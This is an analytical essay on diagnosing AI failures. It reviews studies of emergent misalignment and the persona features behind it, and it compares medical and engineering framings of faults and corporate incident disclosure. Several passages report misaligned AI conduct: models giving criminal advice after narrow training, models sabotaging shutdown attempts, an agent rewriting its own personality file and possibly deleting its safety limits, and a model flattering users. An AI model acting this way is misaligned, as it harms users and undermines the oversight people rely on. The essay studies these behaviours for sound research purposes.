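In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a failure they called emergent misalignment. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone could not explain it. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

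*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looks for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers produced the same effect by training the model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after this training, using 44 prompts and a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features that had strengthened most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most controlled misalignment. The feature with the most control was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed them. Several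 of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

The researchers offer a plausible explanation. A model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. The new training rewards bad car advice, and strengthening a villain makes that advice more likely, but it also makes the villain's other habits more likely.

The toxic persona feature may also give early warning. It strengthened noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But these figures compare models trained on different mixtures, so they don't show whether the feature strengthens before the failure appears within a single model. Researchers would have to follow one model through its training to show that.

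Wang and colleagues also kept incoherent answers to 10% or less when they steered the model, which rules out gibberish as the explanation. But coherence is weak evidence that steering spared other abilities, since a model can get worse at arithmetic and still write coherently.

### The first explanation was incomplete

In December 2025 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that the feature that weakened most during the bad training was normally strong at the start of every reply and seemed to represent the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the badly trained models, with almost no incoherence.

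Yet subtracting such features from a healthy model did little to make it misaligned. Adjusting them can therefore remove the failure but does little to produce it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that a lack of aspirin did not cause. OpenAI calls these features protective and the villainous ones drivers. A full explanation of the failure must include both.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the search method also had a weakness, since the features that change most during training need not cause the failure. They took pairs of good and bad answers by one model to the same prompt and estimated how much each feature had raised the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one. This method found more features that could control the failure than ranking by change did.

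They applied the method to emergent misalignment and to a model that too readily validated users' beliefs, and the same feature ranked first for both. The feature was most active in angry political writing, and adding it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. This is some of the best evidence so far for Jeong's suggestion that different symptoms can share a cause. But the feature could also make any answer more extreme, in which case it might worsen many failures without being the specific cause of these two. Testing it on a dozen unrelated failures would help to distinguish between these explanations.

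Anthropic's work on "persona vectors" (Chen et al., 2025) reached a similar result without a feature dictionary. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that seems to control a trait such as evil. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding the direction causes misalignment and subtracting the direction suppresses it. The paper also cites evidence that adjusting such a direction can reduce training errors faster than learning the narrow habit alone, which would explain why the habit spreads. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes using such directions to find, before training, the examples that would push a model towards an unwanted trait.

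### Replications and failures in 2026

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned. As in GPT-4o, the training strengthened features for villains, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusing and for the assistant's usual role.

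The researchers picked about 30 promising features per model by reading their descriptions, and 20% of these could produce misalignment. The most effective one produced it in 62% of answers, far more than the bad training had. This feature can clearly cause misalignment, but at a strength that the training may never have reached.

In the three smaller models, the selected features produced misalignment in 2% to 5% of answers on average, compared with 0.2% or less for random features used as a control. So the descriptions helped to find causes, though most of the selected features had no effect.

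In two of the models, the features that were best at producing misalignment did not consistently repair badly trained versions when subtracted. If a feature can produce a failure but subtracting it doesn't cure the failure, the model probably produces the same behaviour through another mechanism.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the cause back to the training text. They searched a million web pages for the ones that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training a model on these pages did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So the subject matter alone is not enough, and the format or the machine-written style must contribute.

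Nadaf's experiment comes closest to the full standard. Nadaf ran the same answers through the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The differences in activation defined a small set of "persona" directions. Nadaf saved these before any of the experiment's bad training, so they were in the model before the failure.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
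|---|---|
| Bad training alone | 27.7% |
| Bad training with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Bad training with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No bad training, persona directions added at the highest usable dose | 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of the same size produced no misalignment. But removing the persona directions only after the bad training eliminated just 36% of the misaligned answers. The failure apparently depends on these directions to develop but can partly persist without them, much as what starts a disease can differ from what keeps it going.

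The experiment did not meet the requirement to spare other abilities. Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow habit of giving bad advice, which the training was meant to teach, so the experiment did not separate the broad failure from the narrow one. In a related test, Nadaf restricted which weights the bad training could change. Misalignment fell somewhat, but so did the model's ability to portray a competent villain on request, which a novelist might want.

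Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt in which a similar intervention, subtracting a persona direction throughout training, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the constant push in one direction by pushing the other way. Nadaf's method deletes the direction instead of pushing against it, and the opposite results show that this difference matters a lot.

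*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival theory, that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable, and not just promote a bad one. The paper suggests testing this by giving a model the harmful training while forcing it to preserve its normal range of characters. If the model still becomes misaligned, collapse isn't necessary for misalignment.

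### Jeong's Neural MRI

Jeong intends Neural MRI to be a more general diagnostic tool. It combines existing methods into five scans named after types of hospital brain scan.

| Scan | What it examines |
|---|---|
| T1 | The model's layout, including its layers and number of weights |
| T2 | Statistics of the weights, such as layers in which they barely vary |
| fMRI | Activations while the model handles a prompt |
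| DTI | Which activations change the answer when the tool corrupts them |
| FLAIR | Unusual patterns, such as neighbouring layers with almost the same output |

Jeong tested the tool on small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, mostly with the prompt "The capital of France is". The first case was a scan of Google's Gemma, meant to show what a healthy model looks like. In the second, the three models' patterns differed so much that any of them could look abnormal beside another, and Jeong concluded that a model is best compared with itself.

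In the third case, Jeong disturbed Gemma's components one at a time in 30 different ways, and its most probable next word never changed. The fourth case compared each model with a version trained to follow instructions. Gemma was more fragile after this training, and 8 of 24 disturbances changed its answer. The number of changed answers fell from four to two for Meta's Llama and stayed at three for Alibaba's Qwen.

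Jeong takes the fourth case as evidence that a scan can predict how further training will affect a model. But the explanation came after the results, and it rests on three models. The comparison for Gemma is also uneven, because the original version continued the sentence with "a" and the trained version with "Paris". Some of the disturbances that changed the trained version's answer were tiny, so another word must already have been almost as probable as "Paris".

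None of the four cases begins with a failure that needs explaining, so they don't test whether Neural MRI can meet the standard for identifying an internal cause. DTI and the disturbances could be used to test whether removing part of a model stops a failure. In the most dramatic result so far, however, knocking out one component in Llama's first layer leaves the model unable to write anything coherent, which is the opposite of a selective effect. Jeong says Neural MRI cannot diagnose a model on its own, since it can't examine the model's instructions or follow changes over time.

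### Failures outside the laboratory

Researchers create emergent misalignment on purpose. The invented Karpathy paper came from a commercial product, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is a single answer to one question.

Anthropic has also used evidence from inside a model to investigate a fault that it caught before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an investigation of this fault with a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores well if it preserves the information needed for the reconstruction.

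In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the descriptions kept suggesting that the user's first language was Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word was not the cause. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the model represented the new language internally well before writing in it. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Anthropic says these examples caused the problem.

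The descriptions would have been weak evidence on their own, because they often contain invented details. For example, the tool may describe a text about a royal dynasty by naming a king the text never mentions. Steering with edited descriptions worked only about half the time in a test on rhymes. The tool was useful here because the researchers could use it to decide where to look and then check the training data directly.

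OpenAI traced a much more widespread quirk without reporting any internal features. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without such creatures, the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

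The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, much as training on bad car advice led a model to suggest bank robbery. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had the habit too. The investigation didn't identify which activations make the model mention goblins. OpenAI hardly needed to know that to fix the habit, because it could inspect its own rewards and data, which outsiders usually can't do.

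### How far to trust these explanations

Critics can fairly object that the explanations are partial and that researchers publish the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. A partial explanation can still be enough to repair a failure, as it was with the Russian answers, but researchers risk mistaking a clean graph for the whole mechanism.

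Another objection is that the features depend on the method. A different layer or a larger dictionary gives different features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no theorem shows the recovered features to be unique or complete. Defenders can reply that several methods have found personas, including OpenAI's dictionary, Anthropic's vectors and Nadaf's contrast between reckless and careful speakers. That is decent evidence that the methods are detecting something real, but not that the boundaries of each feature are real. Some of the agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found matched those in an earlier study, but both studies used the same dictionary.

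The most controlled experiments used fairly small models, and Nadaf's used only one. Persona features are not confined to small models, since they were first found in GPT-4o, a large commercial model. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what the failure was, could grade it automatically, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that stood out most when they compared activations on the training examples alone, without any prompts designed to reveal the failure. However, they had not shown that they could identify it as a cause without knowing what failure to look for.

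A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the feature may be missing from the dictionary or the researchers may have examined the wrong layer. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method finds no problem in a model, people should be only slightly less suspicious of the model.

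## Is medicine the right model for this science?

Researchers traced the causes of two of Claude's failures, a paper it made up and its replies in Russian, without using medical terms. What does the comparison with medicine add, and does it mislead?

### The case for medicine

Jeong claims that doctors and AI researchers face the same problem, because both have to maintain a complex system whose internal states they can't observe directly. Over centuries, doctors have worked out how to tell a symptom from a condition, standardise a test and judge whether a treatment worked. Jeong sees no reason to invent these methods again for AI, and denies that the programme treats models as living things.

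In this account, AI research today resembles anatomy after 1543, when Andreas Vesalius published his study of the human body. Knowing what the liver looked like did not let a doctor tell hepatitis from cirrhosis. Researchers can now see a good deal inside a model but have no systematic way to tell which condition it has. Jeong also hopes that a medical framework would show people who study model internals, design benchmarks or monitor products how their work fits together.

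*Medicine for artificial intelligence* puts more weight on shared names. Doctors in different countries can pool their cases of a disease because they mean the same thing by its name. AI incident databases have no consistent classification, and even experts disagree about what "hallucination" covers, so reports from different databases are hard to combine. The paper cites the term "computer virus" as a precedent, which dates from 1984 and changed how people understood malicious software. The precedent is a good one, partly because people could use the term without believing that software was alive.

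The paper also claims that AI can have diseases because it resembles the human brain in structure and function. For example, it likens "wireheading", in which an AI maximises its own reward signal, to addiction. This argument is much weaker, and the programme doesn't need it, because researchers can pool cases under shared names whatever the system is made of.

### What counts as a healthy model?

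A doctor who calls a heart diseased is judging it against its function, which is to pump blood regardless of what the doctor wants. A language model's proper function could be defined in at least two ways, as the behaviour that training rewarded or as the behaviour its developers wanted. The flattering version of GPT-4o may have been very good at what training rewarded, since OpenAI had added a reward for users' approval. Anyone who calls it diseased is judging it by what its developers wanted.

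*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites Jerome Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a dysfunction that harms the person who has it. The paper leaves open whether a machine can be harmed. If it can't, no AI model has a disorder in Wakefield's sense, however much it harms people.

Jeong faces the same difficulty with Hazel_OC, the agent that kept editing its own personality file, and accepts that such drift is not always pathological. An agent that refines its rules may be improving, while one that deletes its safety limits is getting worse, though the process is the same. Jeong would distinguish them by the direction and consequences of the changes, but this still requires someone to judge which direction is bad.

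Engineers have this problem too, since their definition of a failure depends on somebody deciding what counts as correct service. The objection therefore doesn't favour engineering over medicine in principle. In practice, though, engineers are used to writing down their requirements, whereas "healthy" sounds like something you could discover by examining the model, so a diagnosis should state which requirement the model broke and who set it.

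Copying a model helps a little. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a copy preserves the model's earlier functioning, which a doctor would like to have for a patient. But this comparison only shows that the model has changed, and a model that has flattered people since its release has no healthy earlier version to compare it with.

### Patients with different anatomies

Neuropsychologists could use the patients HM and KF to test one theory of memory because they assumed that people's minds are organized in the same way. That assumption may not hold for AI models, which companies build and train differently. Companies may also replace a model within months, before anyone has collected enough cases of a disorder.

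Jeong goes further and argues that today's models have nothing like separate organs. Further training on medical questions may also alter weights that the model needs for grammar or safety. Jeong's proposed remedy, the Layered Core Hypothesis, is to build models with three layers: a stable one for basic language and reasoning, another for specialist knowledge, and a third that changes with experience. This is still only a hypothesis. Redesigning a system to make it easier to diagnose is normal in engineering but impossible in medicine. Today's models may also be less uniform than Jeong assumes, since Han and colleagues disturbed a model's language neurons while largely sparing its reasoning.

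One reply to the objection is that some findings do carry over between models. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern of deficits in six models, and several groups have found persona features in models from different companies. Shared ancestry may explain some of this agreement. Jeong proposes a "model phylogenetics" to trace which models inherited their data, design or training from others, because related models may share weaknesses. Finding the same fault in several related models therefore doesn't show that AI models in general are prone to it.

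Rapid replacement matters less for open-weight models, because researchers can keep the weights and run them again decades later. Nobody can test HM again.

### What clinical words suggest

Critics also object that words such as "delusion" and "anxiety" suggest a mind that suffers, and nobody has shown that a model has one. Jeong answers that the framework makes no claim that models are conscious, but Jeong's wording sometimes suggests that they are. Jeong nicknames Mistral "The Delusional" and Claude Haiku "The Neurotic Poet". Jeong also describes a short-lived helper agent as having "what appeared to be genuine cognitive experiences", based on what the agent had written about itself.

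Human terms can also mislead researchers about causes. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that describes AI failures in terms such as deception and self-preservation. In one experiment, models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

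Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments on emergent misalignment. They trained a small model on unpopular tastes in art and design, which are unusual but harmless, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. When they rescored one set of answers with different graders and cut-offs, the misalignment rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf's rate of 27.7% is well above this range, while the 6% that Betley's team found on their fixed set of questions is within it, though the models and questions differed.

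Gupta and colleagues would allow human terms as long as the evidence matches the claim. A researcher who says a model has an internal mechanism for deceiving people would need more evidence than one who says it produces false statements. This seems right, and it leaves most of the medical programme intact, because researchers can use case reports, controls and follow-up without implying anything about a mind. The main problem is psychiatric names, and a catalogue could replace "Existential Anxiety" with "statements of fear about being shut down" without losing any information.

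### Patients that can be copied

In some ways, models suit the medical method better than patients do. Patients differ in age and history, but researchers can run a trial on identical copies of a model, undo any damage, and repeat the experiment.

Schulz and Scheuber describe a test based on how psychiatrists diagnose drug-induced psychosis. Psychiatrists distinguish it from an independent disorder partly by whether the symptoms outlast the drug. The equivalent for a model is to start a new conversation with nothing carried over. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the earlier text; otherwise, it is in the weights.

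Identical copies of a model can still behave differently because their output is usually partly random. Suppose a new instruction cuts failures from 20% of conversations to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 conversations with the instruction and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A hospital might need years to recruit 400 patients, whereas a computer can run 400 conversations in an afternoon. But all those conversations involve one model, like 400 appointments with the same patient, so they reveal little about whether the instruction would help a different model.

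### Fault injection

Engineers already have their own way to study failures. Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and divided AI systems into six layers, from the service that people use down to the hardware. When a service fails, engineers first limit the damage and write an incident report. They then look for patterns across many reports and deliberately introduce similar faults, such as missing data or a delayed message, to see whether the system can handle them. This practice, called fault injection, resembles a lesion experiment, but engineers usually use it to learn what a system can tolerate, not how its parts normally work.

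The medical and engineering vocabularies overlap more than the dispute suggests. Shah and colleagues sort faults into 34 types, which the developers they surveyed considered representative of real failures, but they also speak of symptoms. Jeong uses the term "experimental pathology" for deliberately creating misaligned models to study them. An engineer could call the same experiment fault injection in the training data.

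Because engineers know which fault they injected, they can also check a diagnosis against the right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) with five applications that each use several agents, including one that writes database queries and one that drafts books. They gave each application five inputs and ran each input once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, for a total of 275 runs. The faults included corrupted data, a 15-second delay, and a guardrail (an automatic safety check) that let through a request it should have blocked. All the agents used the same model, with its randomness set to zero.

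The researchers then gave other language models the logs, without the labels, and asked which fault had occurred. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. When the models also saw the log of the matching fault-free run, they identified some faults more easily, but they still almost never detected the bypassed guardrail. The log shows only a request passing a check, so a diagnostician has to know what the policy forbids, which is the problem of defining health again in an engineering setting.

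Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded errors in the model's own reasoning, so their method tests the diagnosis of faults in the software around a model. It offers little help with the museum chatbot that had learned a wrong date.

### One false accusation in two vocabularies

The table uses the case in which ChatGPT falsely described a man as a murderer to show what each vocabulary contributes. The diagnosis and severity grade come from DSA-1, the manual in *Medicine for artificial intelligence*. The other entries show how a doctor or an engineer might continue.

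| | Medical description | Engineering description |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Symptom: a false story mixed with true personal details | Failure: the answer broke a requirement to be accurate about people |
| Classification | Hallucination disorder, severity four | Incorrect output from the service |
| Search for the cause | Rule out similar disorders, such as memory errors and poor document retrieval | Check the training data, weights, search tool and other software |
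| Next test | Ask about other private individuals, to see how widespread the problem is | Supply a false document about an invented person, to see whether the system repeats it |
| Follow-up | Watch later versions for a relapse | Repeat the test before each release |

The medical description draws attention to the model's general tendency. An engineer might close the report once the company had blocked the man's name, even though the model could still accuse somebody else. But the engineering description makes someone state the requirement and look for the fault in a specific place, whereas "hallucination disorder" sounds like an explanation even when nobody knows the cause. DSA-1 also lacks the part of medicine that would help most here, a systematic account of which competing disorders a diagnostician should rule out, and it acknowledges this gap.

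Researchers can use both medical and engineering terms to describe AI failures, but engineering terms seem the better default because they carry fewer assumptions. Medicine's habits, such as ruling out rival diagnoses and following up cases, are more useful here than its names.

### When could a model stand in for a patient?

Some researchers want to reverse the comparison and use AI to learn about human mental illness. In 2026, Wekenborg and colleagues proposed trying psychological treatments on language models before testing them on people. Schulz and Scheuber set three criteria that a model's state must meet to count as evidence about a human psychiatric process.

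The cause criterion requires evidence that something in the model changed and that the model's history caused the change. The natural comparison is with an otherwise identical copy that lacks that history.

The alternatives criterion requires researchers to rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people. The main one is that the model is only continuing a familiar kind of text. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a trauma, and the score fell after it read a relaxation exercise. But GPT-4's training text probably included many descriptions of people responding this way. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may still have had a state resembling anxiety, but the experiment can't distinguish that from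 a plausible continuation of the text. For a state trained into the weights, Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving the training material to a copy that wasn't trained on it and checking whether reading alone produces the change.

The correspondence criterion requires the change to match one theory of the human process and not its rivals. One example is learned helplessness, in which animals that have received inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks they could avoid. One theory held that the animals had learned that their actions were useless. The other held that passivity is the default response to prolonged shocks, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. For decades, both theories predicted the same behaviour. Then researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks. The rats still learned to stop the shocks but were passive in a new task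 the next day, as only the second theory predicted.

Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies. Eleven fully met the cause criterion and 25 partly met it. No study of a model trained on text had used a test to rule out the text explanation. Three of the 43 studies compared a named theory with its rivals, none conclusively, and one of those three was Schulz's own preprint. Two language models rated the studies and gave 41 of them the same overall class, but no human coder has checked the ratings.

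### Can a model be trapped in its symptoms?

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models may carry out some of the computations behind mental disorders. They start from a theory in which a disorder sustains itself because its symptoms cause one another. For example, guilt lowers a person's mood, low mood brings hopelessness, and hopelessness deepens the guilt.

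They looked for such loops in 12 open-weight models. Using texts labelled by symptom, they found features for six symptoms of depression and six of mania. They then asked each model the same 30 questions about these symptoms in each of 50 rounds. When answering a question, the model saw its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. For the first 25 rounds they steered the model towards one symptom, such as guilt, and then stopped. Features for related symptoms became stronger during the steering, and many stayed strong afterwards. The effect was larger in bigger models.

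The study meets the cause criterion fairly well. The researchers could compare the same weights with and without steering, and steering also changed the models' decisions in simulated social situations and games. But the weights never changed. After round 25, only the text of the earlier answers carried the state forward, so a fresh conversation would remove it. The model may have been "trapped" only in the sense that a model tends to write another gloomy answer after reading 29 of them.

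That possibility is also the main difficulty under the alternatives criterion. In the first round, the steered and unsteered models read the same questions, so the text can't explain any difference between them. From the second round on, they read different answers, so the text could explain a difference, and the evidence for a loop comes from these rounds. Researchers could test this by giving an unsteered model gloomy answers written by a person and checking whether its gloom lasts as long as the steered model's.

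Lee and colleagues accept that pattern matching is part of the explanation but say the underlying mechanism could still resemble the human one. Their results don't show whether it does. They also object that "persona" is too loose a term to yield testable predictions. But OpenAI and Nadaf have tested personas by suppressing or removing the features or directions associated with them, and researchers could try the same here.

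Their strongest evidence is that larger models with several active symptoms were worse than those with one at following an instruction to answer normally. They argue that a tendency to stay coherent can't explain this, because a text with one symptom is more coherent than a text with several. This argument is doubtful, since a person who feels guilty, hopeless and worthless is a more familiar character than one who feels only guilty.

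The study is weakest on correspondence, because it doesn't compare the network theory with a named rival. The spread from one symptom to others seems to count against a theory in which symptoms share a hidden cause and don't affect one another. But anyone who has read about depression could predict that gloomy answers would spread, and Schulz and Scheuber discount results that are predictable in this way.

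Lee and colleagues say their findings are not evidence that models suffer. The findings could still matter for AI pathology, because an agent that rereads its own notes might stay hostile or gloomy long after the original cause is gone.

### Similar choices, different mechanisms

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe a more general mistake, which they call the ascription fallacy. Someone commits it by explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains a person's, because the two outputs are the same. They apply LAPITHS, their framework for checking such claims, to a language model called Centaur. Other researchers trained Centaur on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments and presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but it was trained to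 do so.

One of those experiments is a game in which players choose a rocket, land on a planet and then choose an alien who may have treasure. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models information about the game's rewards and measured each one's error in predicting people's choices. Centaur's published error score was 0.51 and the best of the five scored 0.54, while random guessing would score 0.69. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a close fit to human behaviour doesn't require a humanlike mechanism.

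The conclusion is sound, but the experiment supports it less than it seems to. The researchers acknowledge that they had to estimate their models' scores by a different method from the one used for Centaur. When they withheld information about the current round's reward, two of their models scored 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing. The near tie therefore depended heavily on what the models could look up.

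They also give Centaur 0.42 out of 1 for "cognitive plausibility". Half of that score depends on how closely its design follows theories of human learning, and the rest on its range of abilities and its match to human performance. Centaur loses marks for having no senses or body, which has little to do with choosing rockets. Other reasonable weightings give scores from 0.32 to 0.51.

The ascription fallacy is also a risk in lesion studies, when a damaged model matches a patient's scores on a naming test.

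## What do AI companies keep from those who study failures?

The company that makes an AI model can examine its weights, its training data and the records of what it did for users. Outsiders mostly see only what the model writes, so they can't use some of the methods of AI pathology and probably never hear about most failures.

### What each method needs

In this table, a "closed" model is one that a company offers only as a service.

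| Method | What it needs | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? | On an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting failures by symptom | Outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating a test or replicating a case | Outputs and a fixed version | Only while the company offers that version | Yes |
| Writing a full case report | Logs, instructions and version | Only for their own use of the model, often without the instructions | Yes, for systems they run themselves |
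| Comparing an error with the model's chain of thought | Full reasoning text | Depends on the company | Yes |
| Probing, finding features and steering | Activations | No | Yes |
| Lesion experiments | Weights or activations | No | Yes |
| Tracing a fault to training | Training data, rewards and earlier versions | No | Rarely |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they had made public. Four of its 100 indicators cover how a company wants its model to behave, including whether users can see the model's intermediate reasoning and a default system prompt. Anthropic met all four, OpenAI met three and Mistral met none.

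Publishing a model's weights does little to help outsiders trace a fault to its training. If Anthropic had published the weights of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, outsiders still would not have had the half-translated training examples that led it to answer in Russian. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Some models are fully open, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

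### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about serious risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete statements in an annual report can lead to fines, lawsuits or even criminal charges. The companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission are therefore a reasonable place to look for honest accounts of AI failures.

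In the peer-reviewed study *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how many known AI incidents appear in company reports. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue drawn from media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each match, they searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events that the company issued in the 12 months after the incident.

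| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Two of the four identified incidents had been very expensive. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The filings identified none of the 57 errors by generative AI, which includes chatbots. Even their general language mentioned both the type of technology and the type of harm for only 84 of the 278 incidents.

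These figures don't show that the companies broke the law. Companies have to report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's false statement may not qualify. The study also didn't cover blogs, press releases or calls with investors, so it would have missed a detailed account on a company's website.

The sample is narrow too. Of the 307 incidents, 238 involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft. The study excluded 243 others because they involved private companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic both still were in late 2025. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 incidents and found no missed disclosures. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%, or roughly 20 missed disclosures in addition to the seven they found. Even then, the filings would have left out about nine incidents in ten.

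*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked only whether a company had mentioned the type of risk at all. For half of 1,901 incidents, the company had not done so either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of cases for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% for harms to society, such as damage to the news media. But even a warning that software may make mistakes doesn't help someone investigate a particular mistake. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

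### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. The average score in the latest edition, from December 2025, was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but its fall the next year may exaggerate how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues changed the test. They introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine as they were and made others stricter. For example, a vague description of a model's abilities used to earn a point, but a company now has to list the abilities it aimed for in post-training. They also scored a different set of companies, including Chinese ones for the first time.

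Some of the decline is real. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Seven companies agreed to prepare their own reports for the index, down from 14 the year before.

The total score is a poor guide to how useful a company is to AI pathology, because disclosing water use counts as much as publishing the weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek average only 29, but researchers can download their models and damage or steer them. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scores 72 but keeps its weights private.

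### How secrecy distorts a catalogue

Researchers who can't see companies' records depend on public incident databases, which in turn depend on the press. Chincholikar and Chawla point out that the AI Incident Database misses many failures that companies resolved internally or the press barely covered. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event.

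The resulting counts depend on how much attention a failure attracts as well as how often it happens. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot. It insults a user in one conversation per million, and it forgets to mention a dangerous drug interaction in one per 10,000. Journalists report one in ten of the insults, because screenshots of them spread quickly, but only one in 10,000 of the omissions, because hardly anyone notices them. The catalogue will contain ten insults and one omission, although the omissions were 100 times as common.

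Selective reporting can also create false patterns. A small company's chatbot may get into the news only if it does something terrible, while any slip by ChatGPT gets reported. In a catalogue built from the news, small companies' chatbots would seem to fail more severely even if all chatbots failed in the same way.

Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. The OECD's monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, whereas the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). Part of the difference is that the OECD also counts hazards, which need not have harmed anyone. The OECD notes that AI incidents have lately received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures how often AI systems fail. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported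 artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures for past years, so a recent drop may later disappear.

To turn a count of failures into a rate, researchers need to know how much people used the system. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed figures on the use of its main model. If reports of a failure double in a year, outsiders can't tell whether the model got worse, twice as many people used it, or journalists became more interested.

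The manuals of AI disorders have these problems too because they draw on publicly reported incidents. Their categories can still be useful, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. But the number of cases in a category is weak evidence of how common that failure is, and a dangerous failure that nobody notices may have no category.

### Models that no longer exist

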